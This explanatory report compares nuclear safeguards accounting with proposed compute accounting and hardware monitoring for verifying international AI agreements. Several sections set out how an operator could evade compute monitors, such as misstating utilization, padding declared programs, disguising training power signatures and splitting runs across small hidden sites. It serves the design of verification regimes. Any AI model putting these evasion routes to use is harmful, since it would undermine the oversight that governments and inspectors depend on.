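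Over about 25 years, a nearby reprocessing plant measured a total of 206 kg less plutonium than reactors had supposedly sent it. Japan later attributed 106 kg of the gap to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely. The IAEA expects an error of about 25% in accounts of stored waste, which for the 106 kg in liquid waste is about 26 kg, or enough plutonium for three bombs.

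### A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year

The IAEA expects a 1% error in the material balance of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, one standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In about a third of years, the balance would be more than 80 kg above or below zero even if no plutonium had been diverted.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years, the alarm has to be at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. The theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

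3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this formula in 1990 to estimate a threshold of 246 kg for Rokkasho, a very large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning. Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more thefts, but even a false alarm every fifth year would lower the threshold only to about 199 kg.

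More frequent balances help much more. The error is about 1% of the material the plant has handled since the last balance, so a shorter period makes it smaller in kilograms.

| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | One standard deviation | Loss with a 95% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Ten days | 219 kg | 2.2 kg | 7 kg |
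| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the error in measuring the plant's contents on the day of the balance. A full stocktaking, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week, so it can't be done weekly, and the operator has to estimate the stock while the liquid is still flowing. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that Rokkasho's operator built scale models of some equipment to learn how much plutonium it holds during operation. The plant's sampling system could not take samples from many tanks at once, so the inspectors planned checks about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

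Slow theft is also harder to catch than sudden theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes only about 0.2 kg between ten-day balances. Inspectors can add up the year's results. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 13 kg. But if an instrument always reads 1% high, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

According to Ehinger and Johnson, it was always clear that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at Rokkasho. The plant therefore has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. These do not reduce the 80 kg, but a thief who takes an amount too small to show in the books still has to get it out of the building. No one yet knows how well this works in commercial operation. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects construction to finish in the fiscal year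 ending in March 2027, and no plutonium to be recovered that year.

Accountancy does catch large losses, though sometimes late. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium in 2004 and 2005. The first warning came from the plant's accounts, not its safety instruments. It came only after eight months, even though the operator had earlier described its frequent material balances as "fully operational."

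### Chips stay, but chip-hours do not

A balance of chips should come out at exactly zero, like a balance of fuel assemblies. If an operator secretly ships 10,000 chips to another site, a full count will be short by 10,000, but a count cannot detect a forbidden training run on chips that stay in their racks.

To notice the run, inspectors have to account for the chips' time. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Unlike plutonium, an unused chip-hour can't be stored or counted later. There is no opening or closing stock, and the equation becomes:

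unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified uses − verified idle time

The closest nuclear equivalent to a forbidden training run is the misuse of an enrichment plant. Lyman warns that someone could use a small part of a large plant's capacity to make highly enriched uranium, and all the centrifuges would still be there afterward. But centrifuges take in uranium and produce enriched uranium, and inspectors can look for both. A training run needs only electricity and data, and it produces a file that the operator can copy elsewhere and then delete.

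The difference matters most when the accounts don't balance. At the Japanese fuel factory, the operator could open the gloveboxes years later and recover the powder. Chip-hours can't be recovered once they've been used, so inspectors depend on evidence recorded at the time.

### How compute accounting works

Mauricio Baker returned to this problem two years after the 2023 report, this time with a team. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose compute accounting for known data centers. It has four steps:

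1. The monitor counts the hours during which the chips were active.
2. The operator declares its workloads confidentially, and the monitor verifies them, for example by running parts of them again.
3. The monitor calculates how much of the chips' time the verified workloads explain.
4. The monitor subtracts this from the total and considers whether the remainder is enough for a violation.

Hidden data centers are outside this calculation, and inspectors have to look for them separately.

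In an appendix, Baker and colleagues explain why they would account for compute rather than another resource AI needs, comparing six resources by how specialized they are for large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Monitoring a specialized resource is less intrusive because inspectors see less unrelated activity, and a bulky resource is harder to hide. Only compute does relatively well on both measures. Algorithms are fairly specialized, but both algorithms and training data take up very little space. Researchers are only somewhat specialized, since they also do other work. Electricity needs large power plants but has many other uses. Some data centers need hardly any water because they cool their chips with electric chillers.

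The comparison makes a convincing case for choosing compute over AI's other inputs, but it leaves out whether a resource still exists after it is used. Plutonium does and a dataset may, but compute and electricity do not. Compute may therefore be the best AI input to account for and still be much harder to account for than plutonium.

The third step is the hardest. Inspectors can calculate quite precisely how many operations a declared workload needs, from the size of the model and the amount of data. They don't know how long the chips should have taken, because chips rarely work at full speed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

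| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Assume that the chips ran the declared work efficiently, and calculate how long it should have taken | The assumed speed may be wrong |
| Estimate how many operations the chips did, for example from their power use, and compare this with the declared number | Chips use different amounts of energy per operation, and they repeat some operations |
| Check whether the chips' physical behavior over time matches the verified workloads | A shortened workload might look the same |

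*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the goal as showing that the operations in all verified workloads add up to the data center's total capacity. "Capacity" would have to mean what the chips can realistically do. In the earlier examples, the chips reach only 40% of their peak speed, so even an honest operator's list of workloads would leave 60% of peak capacity unexplained.

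### Slow chips

The share of peak speed that chips reach is called utilization. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have fitted one to the other. With the first method in the table, the calculation is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose 100,000 chips run declared workloads for 90 days at 40% utilization. They do about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 216 million chip-hours. If the monitor assumes that a good operator would reach 50%, the same work should have taken only 173 million chip-hours. The other 20% of the chip-hours would then be unexplained, even though the operator is honest.

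The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the monitor assumes 40% but the operator has secretly reached 50%. The operator can finish all the declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for a forbidden run of 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That run is almost eight times the limit in the example training rule, but the monitor's accounts would show no discrepancy.

Baker and colleagues would therefore have the monitor assume a high but achievable utilization. The monitor could help operators below that level reach it, which would also reduce their electricity bills. This would mean sharing engineering knowledge with a rival, but Baker and colleagues note that the gains are limited because training commonly reaches about 50% utilization already. Some operators also have good reasons to run chips below full speed, such as answering users faster, and would need another way to show that they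 are doing so.

Estimating each chip's speed separately is not enough either, because an operator can hide spare capacity by misreporting which chip did which job. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in an hour, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator reports 100 units of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, which would take each server the full hour. If it secretly swaps the jobs, both servers finish in half an hour and are free for the other half. Baker and colleagues would require operators to assign jobs to chips efficiently, which an honest operator would usually want to do anyway.

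### Repeated and idle work

During training, chips often calculate the same intermediate result twice because recalculating it is faster than storing it and fetching it from memory. If a run needs 100 operations and repeats 25 of them, the chips do 125. A monitor who accounts for only 100 will find a fifth of the work unexplained. The agreement could forbid repetition, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally has no such repetition, so its accounts are easier to balance in this respect.

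A cheat could also exaggerate the declared work. Baker and colleagues consider these tricks and possible responses:

- **Claiming the same work several times.** The monitor could look for duplicates and near-duplicates, and require operators to keep them rare by storing results they expect to need again.
- **Adding useless calculations to the declared program and then skipping them.** The monitor could have software or an AI model search the program for calculations that do not affect the result.
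- **Using a shortcut to get the model's answers without running the whole model.** The monitor could ask for the intermediate results too.

They consider useless calculations the hardest of these to detect. A nuclear operator could similarly hide a theft by overstating how much plutonium it had thrown away. Inspectors can remeasure a waste drum, though not very accurately, but they have to infer from the program and the records that a calculation never took place.

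An operator could also hide computation by reporting working chips as idle. If it says that 10% of the 100,000 chips were off for 90 days when they were working, those chips could have done 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The claim needs evidence, such as a meter reading that shows the chips drew no power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a secure processor attached to each chip could confirm that the chip was idle or offline. Waiting for repairs is a smaller problem, since it idled 0.4% of the cluster's capacity in the earlier repair example, which over 90 days is about an eighth of a forbidden run.

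### How much could 5% hide?

Suppose that after all these checks the monitor has explained 95% of the use of 100,000 chips over 90 days. The other 5% is as much as 5,000 chips could do in the whole period. With 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip, and about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, it amounts to:

5,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

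This is more than the 10<sup>25</sup> in the training rule, so the operator could have broken the rule even though the monitor accounted for nearly all the computation. The operator could have used 5,000 chips the whole time, or all 100,000 for four and a half days while making the declared work look slightly slower than it was.

The unexplained share has to be small enough that it cannot hold a forbidden run:

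| Forbidden run (operations) | Largest safe unexplained share over 90 days | Over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32% | 8% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.32% | 0.08% |

The last column matters because a cheater can save the weights at the end of one period and continue training in the next. Monitors therefore have to add up unexplained chip-hours across periods, as inspectors add up small gaps in plutonium accounts to catch a slow theft.

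Inspectors may also have to add up unexplained use across data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run. If 1% of use were unexplained at each of 20 clusters with 100,000 chips, the total over 90 days would be about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An operator could also combine unexplained time at declared sites with a small hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving room for this by halving the amount that each part of the system allows.

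### Which margin is easier to shrink?

The plutonium plant's standard deviation over a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The cluster's unexplained 5% is enough computation for about six forbidden runs, so the two margins are similar on these figures.

However, the 1% figure is more reliable than the 5%, because the IAEA based it on operating experience in the 1970s, while the 5% is only an assumption for this example. The difference between 40% and 50% utilization was enough to hide 20% of a cluster's time, so 5% may be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cheats will probably be able to evade this kind of monitoring until there is substantial progress on the open technical problems. A thief at the plutonium plant must also carry the material past cameras and detectors, whereas a cheat in a data center doesn't have to remove any hardware.

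A plutonium plant can reduce its margin with more frequent balances, equipment that traps less powder and waste that is easier to measure. The measurements themselves have improved slowly. Lyman noted in 2005 that the expected error had been 1% for at least 15 years, and the IAEA's 2022 figure is the same.

Compute accounting may have more room for improvement. Monitors could test how fast common workloads run on each type of cluster, and investigate when a chip's behavior does not match the speed they assumed. Secure processors attached to the chips could record the chips' work directly, so monitors would not have to estimate utilization from outside. The limits on connections between chips described earlier would make it much harder to combine unexplained time for one large run, though they would not reduce the amount of unexplained time.

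The cluster's margin also has to keep shrinking as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a run that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now will take about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years. To rule out that smaller run over 90 days, the monitor would have to account for more than 99.9% of the 100,000 chips' use. By contrast, if a plutonium plant cut its error from 1% to 0.5%, its margin would stay at five significant quantities a year for as long as it handled the same amount of plutonium.

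## What can sensors detect about nuclear material and about computation?

A detector beside a sealed container can show that it holds plutonium, and roughly how much, because plutonium emits radiation. Sensors beside a data center can show how much electricity the chips use, and in recent experiments they usually distinguished training from inference. They cannot show whether the training is forbidden, and inspectors can't place them at a site they don't know about. Nuclear inspectors have missed undeclared sites too, but they can look for traces of uranium, and computation leaves no similar traces.

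### What radiation shows

Each radioactive isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic weight) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. Uranium-235 emits strongly at 186 kiloelectronvolts and plutonium-239 emits at 414, so a detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can identify both. It can also measure enrichment, the share of the uranium that is uranium-235. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that only those from the outer few millimeters of a metal block escape. As long as the block is thicker than that, the count is proportional to the enrichment and doesn't depend on the block's size.

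For the same reason, gamma rays are a poor guide to mass. To weigh plutonium without opening the container, inspectors count neutrons, which pass through heavy metal much more easily. Plutonium from a reactor always contains some plutonium-240, and each gram of that emits about 1,000 neutrons a second as its atoms split. A split usually releases two or more neutrons at once, so the instrument counts neutrons that arrive together and disregards most stray ones. The neutrons give the mass of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays give its share of the total:

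plutonium mass = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ its share of the plutonium

If neutron measurements indicate 480 g of plutonium-240 and gamma-ray measurements indicate that this isotope makes up 24% of the plutonium, the calculated total is 2 kg of plutonium. If the true share is 25%, the container holds 1.92 kg, so an error in either measurement causes an error in the total.

Inspectors have to calibrate these instruments with samples of known composition that resemble the item in shape and chemical form. A thicker container wall or moisture in a powder can change the count. Uranium-235 emits hardly any neutrons of its own, so inspectors expose it to a neutron source and count the fissions that follow. Shielding weakens both signals. This is manageable at a declared store, because a shielded container would appear to hold less than the operator reported, but it is a much bigger problem when inspectors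 are searching for unreported material.

Swipe samples, which inspectors take by wiping surfaces, help with that search. A laboratory looks for particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. A uranium particle that size weighs a few trillionths of a gram but contains around ten billion atoms, enough to measure its enrichment. In January 2023, swipes from Iran's Fordow plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. The particles showed how far some uranium had been enriched, but not how much of it there was. Particles also don't always come from the place where inspectors find them. Highly enriched particles found in Iran in 2003 appear to have arrived mostly on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

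### What a power meter shows

Arithmetic has no signature like the 186-kiloelectronvolt line, and a multiplication for a weather forecast can be physically identical to one for a language model. But every operation uses energy, so a monitor can measure power use by clamping a meter around a power cable, without relying on the operator's software. Baker and colleagues note that an inspectorate could add such sensors to existing data centers.

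Energy use puts a ceiling on the amount of computation, but a loose one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip and found a 25-fold range, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many digits the chip keeps. Even when the monitor knows the format of the declared work, the cost ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and hidden work could cost as little as 0.51. The energy that the monitor cannot account for is therefore enough for:

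(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations for each declared one

Hidden work also takes time on the chips. With that limit and an allowance for uncertain idle power, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because capacity refers to the declared format, and hidden work could use a faster one.) That is an upper bound, but they also constructed a case with hidden work equal to 41% of capacity. The bound falls to 5.9% if the monitor can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions apply.

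That is still too much for the training rule. If the same 5.9% applied to the capacity of 100,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, it would amount to 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 90 days, enough for four forbidden runs. A power meter can support the accounts described in the previous section but cannot replace them.

Total energy use doesn't reveal what a computation is for, but the pattern of power use over time reveals a little. Chips in a training run work in step, so their power rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which training peaked at about 97% of the hardware's rated power and inference at about 79%. These were ordinary workloads that nobody was trying to disguise.

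### Heat, cooling, magnetic fields and network traffic

**Heat.** Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so measuring heat provides much the same information as metering power, only later and less precisely. But a camera can detect heat from outside the building. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by a company that sells such monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt data center building. All the cooling units were on the roof but cold, so the building was not yet running. Warm units would have shown that the computers were on, but not what they were doing.

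**Cooling equipment.** The number and size of the cooling units show how much heat a building is designed to remove, even when it is not running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing power of 199,000 H100s. The estimate is based on satellite images, regulatory filings and information about chips. The entry projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028. Each megawatt would then provide 2.7 times as much computing power as it does now, so a monitor estimating computing power from cooling capacity also has to know which chips are inside. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative."

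**Magnetic fields.** The current in a chip's power cable creates a magnetic field, and a nearby probe can track thousands of changes in it per second. This field is the most revealing physical trace of computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2022 study that worked out the structure of neural networks from it. But the field is weak evidence of how much computation a chip is doing, because the usual probes respond only to changes in the current and miss a steady load. A network's structure also doesn't reveal its purpose, since a permitted and a forbidden model can have the same structure.

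**Network traffic.** Chips that train one model exchange corrections after every step, so regular bursts of traffic between them suggest that they are working on the same job. The volume of traffic depends on how the engineers divided the work, so it is a poor measure of how many operations the chips did. Light traffic in and out of a site doesn't rule out training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a small site could take part in a large run with less than 40 megabits per second of bandwidth. That is less than the average American household's upload speed and a ten-thousandth of the capacity of a standard link inside a modern data center. A monitor that could read the contents of the traffic would learn much more than one that could only measure its volume.

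### Experiments on telling training from inference

Several studies in 2026 tested whether a monitor could recognize training from measurements like these. Rahman and Tajdari used readings such as power, temperature and memory use from the chips' built-in sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a separate probe around one chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to look for work that differed from what the operator had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole facility.

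| Study | Hardware | What it distinguishes | Operator not misleading | Operator trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models | Training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | Training, inference, non-AI work | 97% accuracy | At least 99% of training found under three disguises, 48–88% under a fourth |
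| Kimpson | One H200 chip | Declared from undeclared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes of training found |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility | Training from inference | At least 96% of training found in five minutes | As little as 27% found in five minutes, but at least 87% of runs in a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's study is the broadest, with 1,404 runs and 20 families of disguise. Detection stayed above 90% for 15 of the families, even though the classifier had not seen the family it was tested on. However, the method works only if the hardware prevents forgery, because the operator's own system supplies the readings. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training workloads as training. In a cluster of 100,000 chips all running inference, that would be around 3,000 chips at any time.

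A probe that belongs to the monitor avoids the problem of forged readings. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the weights, which doesn't happen during inference. Adding a test for this update raised detection of the most difficult disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a run that normally takes 30 days would take 42 to 98 days. Even a successful disguise would therefore give inspectors more time to find the run by other means.

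Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. The monitor first records the chip doing its declared work, and later raises an alarm when the current differs from that recording. In the test, alarms began a median of three seconds after hidden training did. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the alarm was also on almost constantly during harmless non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which leads to questions rather than an immediate accusation.

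The method depends on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the alarm stayed on for nearly all the time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. When the recording was contaminated with training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any warning. Inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a template have the same problem, because they must first be sure that the template is genuine. Kimpson also used only one small model. A commercial data center runs many models under changing demand, and the recording would have to include every kind of work.

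A single meter at the building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole facility's power use rises and falls. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter could detect this rhythm if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor checking every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day from an honest site. Combining a whole day's readings reduced the false alarm rate to about 0.1%. The most effective disguises made the model learn less efficiently, and in small experiments it needed 93 to 267% more compute as a result.

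These results are encouraging, but they come from a computer model. The training part of the model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real data. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. They did not test the effect of equipment that smooths the power between the chips and the meter.

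Together, the studies make it likely that sensors can distinguish training from inference when the operator is honest. Nobody has published a test on a real cluster of thousands of chips with a capable opponent, so it is unproven whether sensors can do this against a government. Inspectors could reasonably use such sensors now to decide where to look more closely, but not to certify that no forbidden run took place.

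### How the IAEA missed Iraq's program

All of these sensors have to be on or near the site. The IAEA had a similar limitation in Iraq before 1991. Its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center about twice a year, checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. The agency could legally request special inspections elsewhere, but it had no satellite images or intelligence reports that might have given it a reason to, and it took no environmental samples.

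Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Few people outside Iraq were looking for it. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence and few outward signs of how much electricity it could use. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers found the program with the help of a defector and American satellite images. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

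The reforms went beyond the Additional Protocol. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places, and told states to submit plans for a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The agency also began to use satellite images and information from governments, and environmental sampling became routine in the mid-1990s.

Even so, outsiders have usually found the secret sites first. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Western intelligence services knew about Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Sampling has been more useful for confirming suspicions than for raising them. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in the Syrian desert in 2007, Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors who took samples there the next year still found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything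 Syria had declared. If a state cleared out a secret data center in the same way, inspectors might find cables and cooling pipes, but no sample could show what the chips had computed.

### Searching for hidden data centers

A large data center is easier to find from outside than a small enrichment plant. Physicists estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year could run on roughly 100 kilowatts. Ten thousand H100s, enough to break the training rule in a month, need about 10 megawatts, a hundred times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that the chillers at large sites are hard to hide.

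This advantage disappears as clusters get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined the size at which each method of detection stops working:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | An estimated 335–1,325 data centers worldwide |
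| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

Satellites can observe a state's territory without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Public searches also miss much larger sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers below 100 megawatts are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases.

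Grid data can reveal a building that uses a lot of electricity day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use electricity this way. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. An inspectorate would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a site could block.

Procurement records are better at showing who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78%) to an owner, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave on the order of a million without a known owner, enough for ten clusters at the cluster rule's threshold. They conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding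 it.

The best time to look for a hidden data center may be during its construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites could probably track construction of an underwater site but would have much more trouble finding a finished one. It describes ordinary industrial buildings as an easier way to hide chips, so inspectors should probably not concentrate on unusual locations. A tip from someone involved may be more useful than any sensor, as with Natanz and Fordow.

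### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips, mainly because a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them. Such a site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 known data centers have more than 10 megawatts. The power needed for a given amount of computing is also falling by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 6 megawatts today could be replaced in two years by an equally powerful one that needs 2.3.

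Scher and Thiergart add that most data centers have nothing to do with advanced AI. When they wrote in 2024, over 80% of data center electricity went to other work, and some of the buildings handled classified government data. Inspecting them all would be intrusive and mostly pointless. Finally, so few companies make AI chips that new chips are easier to track than new buildings. They would still monitor construction as a second source of evidence.

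Scher and Thiergart's case is stronger when training is spread over several sites. In a distributed run, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of the changes. They give the example of a run on 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. A satellite search that reliably finds a 100-megawatt site may miss all 20, and they think a state would gladly pay an extra 30% to avoid detection.

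Rahman modeled a much more extreme case, in which no site has more than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. In the model, 34 such sites could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations within about two years, using $31 million of hardware. That is about three times the cost of a single cluster, and the result would be worse than that of an ordinary run of the same size. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. These are extrapolations, since the largest published run of this kind used only about a twentieth of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But even if the figures for 10<sup>25</sup> were ten times too low, a government could still afford the run.

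More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances are independent, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If the chance for each site is only 1%, the chance of finding at least one is 18%. Tips and employees who talk are likely to matter more here than satellites, especially in an operation that lasts two years. Even if inspectors find one site, Rahman doubts that they could always prove it was part of a larger run.

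Dividing the chips among many buildings does not hide them from inspectors who have a register. If a state secretly moves 100,000 of 10 million registered chips, inspectors need the same 230 random checks to notice the gap whether the chips go to one site or 20. A distributed run is also less efficient, so it needs more chips and leaves a larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip were tracked, inspectors would have to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. The register would not help them find those chips, so they would depend on sales records, satellites and tips, much as the IAEA does.

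## Can a monitor tell forbidden computation from permitted computation?

A monitor generally cannot recognize forbidden computation by examining a chip, because permitted and forbidden programs use the chip in much the same way. The monitor may instead be able to check that the chip ran only the programs its operator declared. Researchers can already do this very precisely for small models that answer questions. They cannot yet do it for large training runs, and nobody has tested any of these checks against a determined state.

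### Two kinds of dual use

Nuclear material also serves both peaceful and military purposes, but each step toward a weapon changes something inspectors can measure. The share of uranium-235 rises, oxide or gas becomes metal, or fuel leaves the pool for a reprocessing plant. The evidence also lasts. Uranium enriched to 90% stays that way until someone dilutes it, so an inspector who arrives a month late can still measure the enrichment.

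Unlike fissile material, a chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work with no visible change, and it keeps no trace afterward of which it did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material.

Enrichment plants are the hardest test of this contrast, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Enriching natural uranium to 4.5% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. In theory, a plant just big enough to enrich the uranium for the 60 fuel assemblies in a year could turn 650 kg of its own product into enough material for one bomb in about three days. In practice it would take longer, because the operator would have to rearrange the pipes or pass the uranium through the plant several times.

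Fast switching is therefore not unique to chips. But inspectors can measure what a redirected enrichment plant produces, using detectors on the pipes while it is running or swipe samples afterward. To do this, they don't need to know what program the plant's computers are running or what the operator intends. They may still need to know a state's intentions to judge whether it wants a bomb, because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. A chip produces text or a file of numbers, and often nothing in that output shows whether the work was allowed.

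### Checking what the operator declares

Baker and colleagues write that a monitor has to verify both that declared work happened as claimed and followed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place. They propose six layers of verification, each of which would ideally be enough by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, depend on people.

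Treaty proposals so far rely more on people than on these technical checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven call for on-site inspectors, four for checks built into chips, and three for rerunning declared work.

The main technical options differ in what they can show and in what the monitor has to trust:

| Method | What it can show | What the monitor must trust | Works with existing chips? | Readiness in 2026 |
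|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that report their own work | Which program a chip loaded | The chip's maker and the secrecy of its key | Some recent ones | On sale for protecting customers' data, not ready for treaties |
| Recording network traffic | What data entered and left a group of chips | The wiring, and guards or cameras that rule out other exits | Yes | Detailed designs |
| Rerunning samples | That the declared program produced the recorded output | A small separate cluster | Yes | Tested for inference, much less developed for training |
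| Limiting communication | That chips could not exchange enough data for ordinary large-scale training | The cables and the limiting devices | Yes | Simple parts, but uncertain effect on training |

### Chips that report their own work

Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of what they are running, which is called attestation. It works roughly as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks the maker's signature on its basic software and refuses to run anything else.
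2. It loads the operator's program into an isolated area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the data stay encrypted in memory until the computation needs them.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with its private key.
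4. The monitor checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.

Nvidia's H100 has this feature, mainly so that customers can keep secrets from the cloud company whose chips they rent. A matching hash shows that the chip loaded an approved program, but someone must have examined that program first. Approving a general-purpose training program would achieve little, because it could train almost any model. The list of approved programs would have to name specific models and tasks.

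Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the six. They also list what is missing, including a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design and a way to verify a program that its author has deliberately made hard to understand.

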